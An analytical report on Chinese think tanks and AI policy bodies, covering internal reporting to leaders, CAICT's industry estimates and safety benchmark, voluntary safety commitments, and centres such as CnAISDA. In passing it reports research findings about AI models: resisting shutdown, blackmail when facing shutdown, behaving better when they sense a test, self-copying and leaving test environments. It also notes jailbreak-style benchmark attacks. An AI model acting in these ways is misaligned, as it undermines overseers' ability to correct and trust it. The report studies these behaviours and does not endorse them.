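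A leader who finds a report useful may write an instruction on it, but some instructions have much more effect than others. One scholar in Zhao's study received two. In the first, a leader told a named official to have a particular department deal with the matter, and an investigation soon followed. In the second, a leader asked "the relevant departments" to study the report, and little happened. So an instruction is good evidence that a leader noticed a report, but weaker evidence that it changed policy.

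Experts can also reach leaders more directly. Since 2002, scholars have lectured at the Politburo's collective study sessions on subjects including AI. Jargad cites research that found Xi has increasingly used these sessions to promote his own agenda.

### Why institutes compete for written instructions

The party-state set up the present reporting system in 1985, but it was largely closed to outsiders until the early 2010s. One scholar told Zhao that they had not known what an internal brief was before 2013. The scholar's work has since drawn several instructions from Politburo members.

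Zhao argues that central leaders turned to academics, who seemed more detached, because the leaders could not fully trust their usual sources. Local governments obstructed officials who tried to report problems, and critics often accused ministries' research institutes of favouring their own ministry. China's leaders may therefore discount what a ministry's institute tells them about that ministry's policies, as a foreign reader might.

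The Central General Office ranks local Party offices by the reports they supply. The ranking has mattered more since a national forum in 2019, and a low rank can hurt a local leader's chances of promotion. Cities pass the pressure on to their departments. Yinchuan, a regional capital in north-west China, expects each department to submit at least 20 reports a month. A department earns 5 points when the city's Party information office accepts a report, 25 when the Central General Office does, and 30 when a central leader writes an instruction on it. One official admitted that staff in Hangzhou and Beijing look for authors in each other's cities.

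Universities give their scholars similar incentives. A written instruction from a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making group, counts for roughly as much as an article in a leading international journal, and may also bring a cash award. Since 2014, National Social Science Fund projects have been able to skip the usual peer review if they receive an instruction from a leader of ministerial rank or above.

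Chinese universities submitted 8,166 research and consultancy reports to government agencies in 2011 and 25,805 in 2019. On average, agencies at city level or above accepted almost half. An official told Zhao that the Central General Office receives tens of thousands of reports a year, but that China's top leader writes instructions on only a few hundred.

Private think tanks sometimes influence national projects, though Zhao notes that this is unusual. In 2018 Xi wrote an instruction on a report that a private think tank in Shenzhen had sent through the city's Party office. The report helped shape the development plan for the region around Hong Kong, Macau and Guangdong.

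The competition probably affects what scholars write about. The Central General Office accepts only topics that leaders favour and consider practical and urgent, so a study of a distant danger would have to compete with reports on problems that officials can deal with this year. However, internal briefs can be franker than published work, because the Party expects criticism in them, partly exempts them from censorship, and keeps them secret, which gives their authors some protection. According to Zhao, the main risk of annoying a leader with a report is never receiving another instruction from that leader.

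Criticising particular agencies or people is harder. Local officials dislike scholars reporting their failings to Beijing, and may suggest that they avoid certain subjects. Zhao concludes that the system has brought Chinese academics closer to the Party's thinking, even though it also gives them a way to criticise policy.

### How much the public sees

Nanjing University runs the Chinese Think Tank Index, a database of institutes and their work. On Think Tanks' *Building AI trust infrastructure for think tank research* (2026) gives totals for three kinds of output that add up to almost 90,000 items.

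| Type of output | Total in the index | Average per year since 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal briefs | More than 30,000 | 2,744 |
| Research reports | More than 26,000 | 2,249 |
| Newspaper and online articles | More than 30,000 | 2,975 |

Internal briefs make up about 34 percent of the average yearly recorded output, so at least a third of it is not public. The true share is probably higher because some of the research reports must have gone only to the customers who paid for them, but the totals do not show how many.

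The index is also far from complete. In 2019, universities reported five times as many research and consultancy reports as the index records in an average year for briefs and reports together. This is partly because the university figures include scholars who don't work for a think tank. Universities also ran 810 of the index's 1,106 think tanks in June 2025, according to researchers at the Nanjing centre, so the index is a poor guide to how much CICIR or a ministry's institute leaves unpublished.

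*China's foreign policy research institutes*, an older overview, describes confidential internal reports as the institutes' main product and notes that the institutes turn selected ones into public articles. A published article may therefore be a version of a report that officials have already read, but readers cannot see what the author left out.

Public writing serves a different purpose under the 2015 guidelines, which call on think tanks to use the media to explain the Party's theories, interpret policy and calm public feeling. Local and ministry rules repeat parts of this. Shaanxi province's 2018 rules for university think tanks make advice to the Party and government their first task, but also call on them to guide public opinion. The Ministry of Education's December 2023 rules for a new type of social science laboratory describe these laboratories as a means of serving Party and state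 decisions.

Researchers have found ways to criticise policy within these limits. One interviewee told Jargad that someone who wants reform can present it in phrases the Party or its leaders have already used. A text full of official slogans may therefore contain real disagreement, which only a reader who knows the earlier phrases would notice.

Some checks before publication have little to do with politics. In September 2025 the organisers of a Chinese symposium on think tanks issued voluntary principles for responsible research, which call for internal review and, where necessary, outside experts. These checks could make reports more accurate, but reviewers can also use them to look for political errors. On Think Tanks notes that senior Chinese researchers give particular weight to reliability, political sensitivity and accountability when deciding how much to use AI in their work.

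### Private think tanks

Since 2017, think tanks outside the public sector have answered to both the civil affairs authorities that register them and a supervising body. Nine Party and government departments, including the Ministry of Public Security and what is now the Central Publicity Department, issued a joint policy that May. Under the policy, as summarised in China Development Brief's *Chinese government issues new policy on think tanks*, think tanks must report large publications, forums and meetings to the supervising body, and an organisation that has not registered may not operate as a think tank.

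Chongqing's rules from December 2018 apply this policy locally. The supervising body reviews a think tank before it can register, then oversees its political education, Party-building, finances, staff, seminars, foreign contacts and donations from abroad. The think tank needs approval to start a journal, website or social media account. If it has enough Party members, it should set up a Party organisation, which gives its opinion on important decisions, major spending, large donations and foreign activities. If it has too few, the authorities can send someone from outside to do Party work.

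The Chongqing rules also let private think tanks compete for government commissions, apply for city research grants, attend conferences abroad and accept foreign donations if they follow the law. The city wants more of them in fields such as big data and cloud computing, but it seems to want them closely supervised.

These rules cover non-profit organisations. A consultancy registered as a company would apparently fall outside them, although it would still need official goodwill. This may matter for a private body such as Concordia AI, whose exact legal form is unclear.

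Working for companies as well as the government does not necessarily make a think tank more independent. The leading think tank for the cultural industry in Zhejiang province serves both the provincial authorities and private businesses, and tries to benefit from both. When their interests conflict, it puts the Party and government first. It endorses official policy and, where necessary, persuades companies to support it, as it did with a plan to develop a group of islands for tourism.

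The evidence comes mainly from interviews with staff at this one institute between 2019 and 2021, when the Party was tightening its control over culture. Institutes that advise on AI may behave differently, since their company customers are often larger and the government needs their technical knowledge. The case still shows that business income can draw companies towards the Party's policies as well as a think tank towards its customers' interests.

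### Closures, punishment and foreign contact

The best-known sanction is the closure of the Unirule Institute of Economics in 2019. The civil affairs authorities banned it as "unregistered and unauthorised" (quoted in Jargad). That was the official reason, but Unirule had argued for free-market reform for 26 years while the political climate turned against independent institutes. The authorities evidently found it too critical, although MERICS doubts that it had much influence on national policy.

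Neagli (2020), in *Conditional Autonomy in Chinese Think Tanks*, compares Unirule with CICIR and argues that think tanks have freedom as long as they do not threaten the Party's legitimacy. They can threaten it by openly criticizing the Party or by promoting policies or ideas that the Party sees as a danger to its authority. Unirule's liberal economics would fit the second description. The comparison cannot prove the argument, because the two institutes differ in many other ways. CICIR, for example, belongs to the Ministry of State Security, so it was never likely to be shut down as Unirule was. But the argument helps explain why a blunt technical report on AI failures might get a think tank into less trouble than a mild essay on who should control the technology.

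Individuals can suffer more than a lost career. Jargad reports that the authorities have kept Xu Zhangrun, a Tsinghua professor who criticised Xi's rule, under close surveillance and out of contact since 2020.

Others have publicly disagreed with official policy and kept their jobs. Feng Yujun, a Russia specialist at Fudan University in Shanghai, repeatedly criticised Russia's invasion of Ukraine and urged China to keep its distance. MERICS suggests that Feng may have been brave, or that the authorities may have tolerated his criticism because it was useful to them, for instance by giving Europeans hope that China would turn away from Russia, or might even have arranged it. MERICS thinks deliberate messaging is more likely when an article appears in a foreign language or outside China, but readers can rarely tell from the text alone.

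Contact with foreigners has become harder in some ways, although the 2015 guidelines promised to simplify approval for conferences and exchanges. At a Center for China and Globalization seminar in October 2023, think tank experts complained about increasingly restrictive approval procedures for travel and for meetings with foreigners. They also complained that when abroad they had to repeat official messages that did little to persuade their audience. Some criticism of the system still seems to be acceptable, since they could make these complaints at an organised event.

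Private think tanks also need to check a foreign partner's status. In Chongqing, they may work with a foreign non-governmental organisation if it has a registered office whose area of activity covers the city. Otherwise, the project must be filed with the police as a temporary activity.

Diplomatic relations alone can open or close these channels. India and China held four government-backed think tank forums between 2016 and 2019. Exchanges fell sharply after their troops clashed on the border in 2020, and the pandemic reduced them further. They began to recover in late 2024 as relations improved, and in August 2025 China's ambassador to India called for more of them. Such meetings may therefore be hardest to hold during a crisis, when an unofficial channel would be most useful.

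The revised Anti-Espionage Law adds a legal risk. MERICS warns that the law's controls on data give the state wide scope to act, and that Chinese experts who stray too far from the official position risk their careers or even their personal safety. A Chinese researcher who wants to share unpublished test results with a foreign colleague may not know in advance whether the law forbids it.

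## CAICT and its sister institutes under the industry ministry

CAICT helps the industry ministry draft policy, writes technical standards, tests companies' products, manages an alliance of AI companies and publishes statistics on the industry. It therefore has a stake in many of the questions it reports on, such as how large China's AI industry is and how safe its products are.

### What CAICT does for the ministry and for companies

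**Drafting policy.** According to its 2021 catalogue, CAICT had led the drafting of 17 state-level and 112 ministry-level documents since 2013. The State Council issued nine of the 17, and the general offices of the Party and the State Council issued the other eight. The Chinese wording roughly means that CAICT "led the support" for drafting, so officials may have decided the content while CAICT supplied research and text. The catalogue names only some of the documents, so the total is hard to check. On AI, it mentions the State Council's national development plan and the ministry's three-year action plan.

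**Drafting AI standards.** The ministry set up its first technical committee for AI standards in December 2024, according to Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2024). CAICT has led the drafting of two standards that define what counts as the AI industry and as an AI company. It is also leading the drafting of one on how organisations should manage AI risks.

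Companies help to write standards too. A translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, lists the drafters of China's national safety standard for generative AI. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, also under the industry ministry, is listed first, and the others include Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek. These companies know the technology best, but they have an interest in requirements they can easily meet.

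**Testing and certifying.** The catalogue lists compulsory product tests, network access tests for telecoms equipment and assessments of "trustworthy AI", all without prices. Under AI, it lists standard-writing and policy research as consulting services alongside the tests. CAICT evidently sees this combination as a selling point rather than a conflict of interest, since it advertises itself as the only platform in China that covers the whole chain from research and standards to certification and industry promotion.

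**Evaluating AI models.** CAICT has evaluated AI systems as a third party since 2018. Its main platform, Fangsheng, is named after the earliest standardised measure in Chinese history. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that the safety tests cover gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality", as well as whether a model appeals for rights or shows "anti-human inclinations". It also suggests that companies take part largely for commercial reasons, because they can show customers a good score.

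**Running alliances.** CAICT manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which brings together companies, universities and other institutions. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. The ministry uses the alliance to tell companies what it wants. At the alliance's plenary meeting in February 2026, an official from the ministry's science and technology department told members that manufacturing was the "main battlefield" for applying AI, according to GMT8 Press' *The 16th plenary meeting of the Chinese Artificial Intelligence Industry Development Alliance* (2026).

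**Publishing white papers.** CAICT's *Collection of 2023 white papers* has 22 titles, on subjects from brain-computer interfaces to county-level industry. In 2018, DigiChina saw such papers partly as the ministry's attempt to claim a role in new technologies while other agencies competed for influence. CAICT may therefore be using a paper to argue the industry ministry's case against, say, the internet regulator, and a foreign reader could easily mistake that case for the position of the whole government.

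### Where CAICT's interests lie

Nearly all of CAICT's interests favour a high estimate of market size. The ministry can take credit for growth, and the companies that buy tests and join the alliance like to belong to a booming industry.

The ministry wants to show that China ranks well, but evidence that China lags behind the United States also helps it argue for more support. An admission of weakness can therefore serve the ministry's interests.

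CAICT has a commercial reason to stress dangers that its tests can find and its standards can manage. It has much less reason to name a customer's model as unsafe or to say that the industry should slow down.

CAICT's conflicts of interest are a reason to check its findings, not to assume they are wrong. A test that every model passes would soon be worthless to the companies paying for it, and people who test models all year probably write more practical standards than officials would.

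### How large is China's AI industry?

In January 2026 CAICT published a report on the development of the AI industry, *人工智能产业发展研究报告* (2026). The report put the "core" industry at more than 900 billion yuan in 2024, up 24 percent from the year before, and forecast more than 1.2 trillion for 2025. CAICT attributes these figures to its own calculations and does not explain the method.

By August CAICT had estimated the size of China's AI industry in 2025 at over 1.2 trillion yuan, or about $177 billion, according to Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026). Xinhua gave growth rates for each segment but not the amounts, which can be worked out from the 2024 figures in TechNode's *China holds 15% of global AI firms* (2025).

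| Segment | 2024 (billion yuan) | Growth in 2025 | Implied 2025 (billion yuan) | Share CAICT gives for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 309.9 | 59% | 493 | 38% |
| Models and frameworks | 31.5 | 189% | 91 | 7% |
| Applications | 566.5 | 22% | 691 | 55% |
| Total | 907.9 | 40% | 1,275 | 100% |

The implied shares are within one percentage point of CAICT's, so the two years' figures are consistent with each other, though both could be wrong in the same way.

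The main uncertainty is what CAICT counts. Applications make up more than half of the total, and TechNode reports that smartphones, computers and connected vehicles with AI functions drove that segment in 2024. If CAICT counts the full price of an AI phone, much of the "AI industry" total is the value of screens, batteries and cameras. If it counts only part of the price, the total depends on a judgment about which part to include. Models and frameworks, which are closer to what most people mean by AI, make up only 7 percent.

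CAICT's new standards might help by letting everyone use the same definition. But CAICT, which publishes the total, also led the work on deciding what belongs in it.

Outside figures don't settle the matter. Shanghai alone estimated its AI industry at more than 550 billion yuan in 2025 (Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026)), or around 45 percent of CAICT's national total. The remaining 55 percent would have to cover the rest of the country, including Beijing, which is aiming for over 550 billion yuan in 2026 (Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026)), Guangdong, where Huawei and Tencent are based, and Zhejiang, where Alibaba is based. That seems unlikely unless the cities use a broader definition than CAICT. Cities also have their own reasons to report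 high numbers. By this comparison, CAICT's estimate looks cautious.

It looks much less cautious next to the global figure in *AIの動向*, a chapter of a white paper from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The chapter uses data from the company Statista that put the world AI market at $244 billion in 2025. CAICT's estimate for China would be 72 percent of that, which is hard to believe given the size of the American industry. Statista and CAICT must be measuring different things, so dividing one figure by the other does not give China's share of the world market.

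CAICT's counts of companies raise a similar problem. It counted over 5,100 Chinese AI companies in mid-2025, 5,300 in September, more than 6,000 at the end of the year and 6,600 in June 2026. The total grew by more than a quarter in about a year, yet China's share of the world's AI companies stayed at 15 percent. If both figures are right, the world total rose from roughly 35,000 to 44,000. That is possible in a boom, but CAICT may also have changed its definition of an AI company or found companies it had missed.

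### China's rank

The comparisons most flattering to China rely on counts. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) ranked China first because its developers had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large models, a figure from the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The same article used CAICT's figures to report that China had 71 of the world's 271 AI "unicorns", private companies worth at least $1 billion. Neither count measures how good the models are, and a country with many near-identical models would do well on the first.

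CAICT's own report is franker. In its Fangsheng tests, the leading Chinese language models were about as good as foreign ones in basic abilities but clearly behind in reasoning, which CAICT called one of the main causes of the overall gap. CAICT also put investment in American AI companies at $38.1 billion in the first half of 2025, compared with $3.67 billion in China. These passages show that CAICT doesn't publish only good news, though they also support a case for more state help.

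Some of CAICT's favorable findings are based on narrow evidence. CAICT reports that some Chinese chips ran the DeepSeek-R1 model about as accurately as foreign systems, and concludes that they can meet industry's practical needs. It took the foreign result from DeepSeek's technical report, and the passage doesn't name any of the Chinese chips. The comparison also covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the chips are fast or cheap enough to compete.

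In another test, CAICT measured how well 11 named Chinese cloud platforms ran DeepSeek-R1. Between February and September 2025, the average share of successful requests rose from 87.0 to 99.4 percent, and the average wait for the first piece of an answer fell from 3.07 to 1.02 seconds. These results are more useful evidence because CAICT reported what it measured and where, and an outsider could run similar tests today. But CAICT published only averages, which don't show which platforms performed worse than others.

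### How CAICT reports on safety

CAICT's report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), appeared the same month. It is mainly a guide for companies on managing the risks of developing, deploying and using AI, and also describes CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark.

CAICT built the benchmark through the AIIA with more than 30 other organisations. It has over a million test items in more than 30 categories of risk, grouped under three headings: legal and political "red lines", data security and social ethics. Testers also try to get round a model's safeguards using more than 20 methods of attack, such as hiding harmful instructions in a prompt. One set of more than 15,000 items covers AI systems that write code. A 2025 revision added a category for frontier risks.

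The report gives few results. CAICT states that all current large models have fairly serious problems with hallucination, or making things up. It measured rates above 10 percent for language models and above 30 percent for multimodal models, which also handle images or sound. But the report does not name the models, give the number of questions or print the test items. Hallucination rates depend heavily on how hard the questions are, so readers cannot check these figures against another test or use them to choose a safer product.

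Its evidence on frontier risk is easier to trace, because most of it comes from published foreign research. CAICT cites tests by Palisade Research, an American group, in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 runs. It also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs of a test in which it faced shutdown. CAICT takes this research seriously. In its outlook, it warns that AI may one day surpass human intelligence and that nobody can be sure its behaviour would match humanity's core interests.

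The models named in these examples are American. When CAICT describes research on models that behave better when they notice they are being tested, it gives only their sizes, from 32 billion to 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters. The lawsuits over a teenager's suicide and age discrimination in hiring also involve American companies, while the Chinese example of social harm is about a news platform that blocked low-quality AI content.

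This could be deliberate, but American companies and researchers also publish more about their models' failures, which gives CAICT more to cite. CAICT also praises American companies' safety practices, and its industry report names a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as having shown an ability to copy itself. The report adds that researchers at Fudan University found this ability in 11 of 32 Chinese and foreign models.

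The foreword thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, China Mobile and several other companies for their guidance and support, and the text uses some of them as examples of good practice. CAICT doesn't say whether this support included money, but either way the companies helped with a report that assesses their own industry.

CAICT recommends more testing, industry-specific standards and a larger role for third-party testing bodies. Many Western researchers would support these sensible proposals, which would also bring CAICT more work. Throughout, CAICT presents safety as a condition for faster and more reliable growth. Its experts may believe this, but it is also the only kind of safety argument that suits the ministry, the companies and CAICT equally well.

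### The AI safety commitments

In December 2024, 17 companies signed a set of voluntary promises that CAICT had drafted through the alliance. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu were among them. China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) contains six:

- Set up a safety team, with a named leader, and manage risks throughout a model's life.
- Have experts attack models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming") before releasing or updating them.
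- Protect training data and users' data.
- Monitor the security of hardware and software, and prepare for incidents.
- Publish safety measures and tell the public about a model's limits and risks.
- Research the risks of newer systems, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found the text very similar to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies from several countries made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. One important difference is that the Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance, while the Chinese companies promised only to define "realistic" risk baselines. The Chinese text has no penalties and does not require anyone outside the company to check compliance.

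In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed what they had done, and CAICT counted 43 practices, including safety team structures and red-teaming methods. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed. These numbers measure participation, but they don't show whether any company delayed a release or changed a model because of its promises. CAICT seems aware of this gap, since it suggests that third-party tests could verify companies' disclosures.

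CAICT also led work on an expanded version, which it presented at the World AI Conference that month with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) adds a seventh promise, on international cooperation, and a pledge to prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk situations. But the new sixth promise no longer includes uncontrollable elements in agents and robots, which reduces the framework's coverage of loss of control.

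*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) notes that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. A reader commented on the article that companies had not yet been asked to sign, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the first version. CAICT's announcement fits the reader's account better because it names the institutions that launched the framework but no company signatories. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that the company had changed its position.

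The article's broader criticism is harder to answer. Elmgren and colleagues judged that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the separate Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also found gaps in the evidence on Western companies. It recorded that Google DeepMind and Meta had published safety frameworks but could not tell how far the companies had put them into practice. For Anthropic, it relied partly on the company's own survey answers. Checks on Western companies' promises therefore also depend heavily on self-reporting, but more outsiders are free to criticise those companies in public.

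CAICT would find it awkward to criticise companies publicly for breaking their promises. It helped to write those promises, provides the alliance's secretariat, sells tests to the alliance's members and presents the programme abroad as a success. If a large company did break its promises, CAICT might well raise the matter in private, where foreign readers would not see it.

### How CAICT shapes policy

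CAICT does more than pass on the ministry's orders. Zhang (2025) argues in *Navigating the In‐Between Space*, a study in *Global Policy*, that CAICT and Tsinghua's security centre, CISS, both help to shape AI governance by acting as "boundary brokers" between government, companies, academia and, in some cases, experts abroad. They do so in subtly different ways because they are different kinds of organisation with different relationships to the government.

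CAICT's roles make this argument plausible. Officials who want to regulate a new kind of AI product need to know what companies can do, and companies need to know what officials will accept. CAICT talks to both and often writes the first technical definition, which can determine which products a rule covers. The resemblance between the Chinese and Seoul commitments suggests that foreign ideas can enter in the same way.

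This influence is hard to measure. When the ministry adopts a CAICT proposal, published documents rarely show whether CAICT persuaded officials or proposed what it already knew they wanted. But because of the influence, a CAICT report can contain the wishes of companies and the views of CAICT's own experts as well as the ministry's position. A new proposal in a report is not yet policy, but it is worth watching because it may become a standard.

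### CCID

CCID, the ministry's other large research institute in this field, combines similar roles. It also controls companies, which gives it a more direct commercial interest than an institute would have from selling services alone.

Its publications have a similar mix of purposes. In April 2025 CCID published *人工智能手机产业研究报告* (2025), a report on AI smartphones. The foreword describes the phones as a likely new pillar of the smartphone industry and lists the report's aims as promoting the industry's "high-quality development", building consensus within it and providing a reference for the departments that regulate it. The report thus both promotes a product and advises its regulators. AI smartphones also help drive the largest segment of CAICT's market estimate, so how the ministry's institutes define them affects the reported size of China's AI industry.

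## Academy and university centres and their assessments of AI risk

The starkest Chinese warnings about advanced AI come from a small group of scientists and scholars at academies, universities and a few newer centres. They often sign the same international statements and belong to the same national network, so warnings from several institutions may come from the same few people.

### The centres and the people who lead them

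Zeng Yi studies brain-inspired AI and AI ethics. In 2025, Singer and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, described him as a professor at the CAS Institute of Automation, the director of Beijing-AISI and a member of a high-level committee that helps shape China's AI policy. A November 2026 report that Zeng co-led lists him under Renmin University and Beijing-AISI, but not CAS.

Beijing's city government created Beijing-AISI. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in its review of 2024 that Beijing had set up an AI safety and governance lab that September, evidently Beijing-AISI. Shanghai's government had set up its own lab in July, but Concordia had seen no news of its work since.

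Zeng signed a 2023 statement by the American non-profit Center for AI Safety that puts the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He has also warned the United Nations Security Council about this risk.

At Tsinghua, Xue Lan's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) works on policy more than on the technology. It makes recommendations for Chinese regulation, analyses other countries' rules and organises conferences that cover frontier AI risk. Tsinghua, which backs the institute, is a public university, and the presidents of such universities are generally Party officials. Xue advises the State Council and chaired the science ministry's advisory body that published ethical norms for AI in 2021. He also co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

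Andrew Yao, who heads Tsinghua's College of AI, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Xi Jinping has praised his work in a public letter. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said, "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed non-profit that both builds and tests models. In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier AI risk, which they updated a year later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) explains how the first version works. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs stronger protection and more oversight before work continues. Crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on the model's further development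 or release. One red line covers models that make it easier to obtain and spread harmful biological agents. The laboratory has also published the results of its own frontier risk tests.

The laboratory also has influence over official standards. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a working group on AI safety standards, apparently under the committee TC260. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency team and other bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

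Concordia AI, the outsider among these bodies, calls itself a "mission-driven, independent social enterprise", a description that names no owner or funder. In October 2023, when it was still called Concordia Consulting, it released an English-language survey of about 160 pages, summarised in the online post *New report on the state of AI safety in China*. Its staff later told the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, that they wrote the survey because Chinese experts followed Western safety research daily, while foreigners often knew very little about China's. They also said that Britain was then debating whether to invite China to the first AI safety summit, and that Concordia wanted China to attend.

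Concordia's purpose depends on Chinese and foreign experts having something to discuss, so it has some reason to show foreigners that Chinese institutions take AI risk seriously, even if nobody in the government asks it to.

### How China got a counterpart to the AI safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) grew out of this group. Drawing on dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues trace it to several well-connected experts and do not credit any one person with proposing it.

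Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023 at the Bletchley Park summit, which China attended. Some leading Chinese experts then wanted a similar institute in China. In June 2024 the American scientist Max Tegmark raised the subject at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre, and several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic.

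A month later, the Party's Central Committee set a goal of building a system to supervise AI safety. The decision did not specify the risks. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations", which have little to do with losing control of AI. But a senior official in Jiangsu province then called for research on "frontier safety technology" in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. Some took the decision as a sign that top leaders might see frontier AI safety as a priority, though it did not necessarily mean that China planned an institute.

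Several groups then seem to have competed for the role. New bodies appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites presented as representing a Chinese safety institute. Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". CnAISDA eventually took a similar name, though Beijing-AISI is not a member.

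CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at an event that I-AIIG and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute held alongside the Paris AI summit. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who leads Tsinghua's security centre, publicly championed it, though its website does not mention her. She presented it as China's equivalent of other countries' safety institutes and wrote in the *South China Morning Post* that it had government support.

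Besides the five founding institutions named earlier, the members are Peking University, BAAI and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Singer and colleagues were most surprised to find CCID, the industry ministry's institute, among the members, since it had played little part in international AI policy. They suggest it might be there to provide administrative support, or to represent industrial development against the safety experts.

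A network suited the government, which did not have to choose among the rival institutions, create a new agency or commit to an approach to regulation. Canada, France and India had already divided similar work among existing organisations. CnAISDA's launch document calls for thresholds that would give early warning when an AI system could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's survival, whereas France and India did not mention loss of control when they announced their institutes.

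### What CnAISDA can and cannot do

CnAISDA gives foreign governments and institutes a single Chinese body to contact, and gives its experts a better platform for advising their own government. In June 2025 it had no visible staff, research team or budget of its own, whereas the British institute started with about £50 million a year and had over 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA did not test models itself, although CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory did. CnAISDA also did not appear to have any authority over Chinese developers.

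It is also unclear what the state provided, and there is no public evidence that its support included money. Singer and colleagues found the claim of official support credible but could not tell which part of the government had given it. They guessed that it was the economic planning agency, the NDRC, and this fits what Sheehan later heard.

Some of the barriers to cooperation are on the foreign side. The international network of safety institutes began without China, and DigiChina interpreted CnAISDA's launch as a bid for a seat in the network. The US government has put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations named. This could complicate American contact with CnAISDA. Cooperation with some other governments may be easier, since Singapore has worked with BAAI on testing models for weaknesses.

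Since then CnAISDA has become more visible, mostly by hosting events. In July 2025 it ran the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event.

A year later it organised a closed evening workshop at the same conference. More than 70 people came, including members of British, American and Indian delegations and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao told them that frontier AI carries three main risks: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", apparently meaning damage to people's thinking. The Tsinghua institute's account of the workshop, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), describes CnAISDA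 as "representing China" and promises more research on testing.

But the tests and standards speakers presented came from Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory. The account doesn't mention CnAISDA having a testing team, a budget or a seat in the international network. Almost a year and a half after Paris, CnAISDA still seemed to be mainly a place for its members to meet foreigners.

### The World Internet Conference report

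Two documents from November 2026 show more fully how these centres assess AI risk. The first is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which Zeng led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge.

Despite its name, the World Internet Conference is a permanent organisation based in Beijing. The internet regulator, the CAC, and the government of Zhejiang province started it as an annual event in 2014, and it became an international organisation in 2022. It is unclear who funds it now, because the report names no funder and does not indicate whether the conference's members contributed money. Its connection with the CAC matters because most of the institutes that write about AI risk are not part of the CAC, the lead regulator.

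The report's contributors include CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, along with the British computer scientist Wendy Hall and staff of SaferAI, a Western safety group. Its writers all work for Renmin University, Beijing-AISI, the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the conference. According to a note, the conclusions do not represent any institution or country. The report does not cover military AI.

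Zeng's team sorts risks into five groups by their effects. It treats crime and misuse, false information and failures in critical systems as the most urgent, because they already do considerable harm. Damage to jobs, education and independent thinking builds up more slowly. The fifth group, catastrophic and existential risks, has the least evidence from real events, and most of what is known about it comes from tests and expert judgment.

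The report supports its account of rising harm with a count of media reports of AI incidents and hazards, which rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025. The 2026 count had passed the 2025 total by August. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as the report acknowledges, the count depends on what journalists cover and how software sorts their stories.

Zeng's team still takes loss of control seriously. It cites cases in which American companies' models left their test environments and affected real systems, and warns that nobody can scientifically guarantee control over superintelligence. The team does not call for a halt to work that could lead to superintelligence, but concludes that such work "should be approached cautiously" until it is adequately safe and controllable. Its recommendations go well beyond labelling and content. It says that before release, developers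 should test for dangerous capabilities, set limits in advance and keep the ability to shut a system down.

The authors assessed the governments of 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public evidence up to the end of August 2026. Only five countries had what the authors consider relatively stable arrangements for controlling how AI systems are deployed, and only six had them for reporting incidents and near misses. A chart covers the countries individually, but the text discusses China's weaknesses only as part of a group of eight upper-middle-income countries, including Brazil and Viet Nam. The authors say this group needs clearer accountability and better international coordination, among other things.

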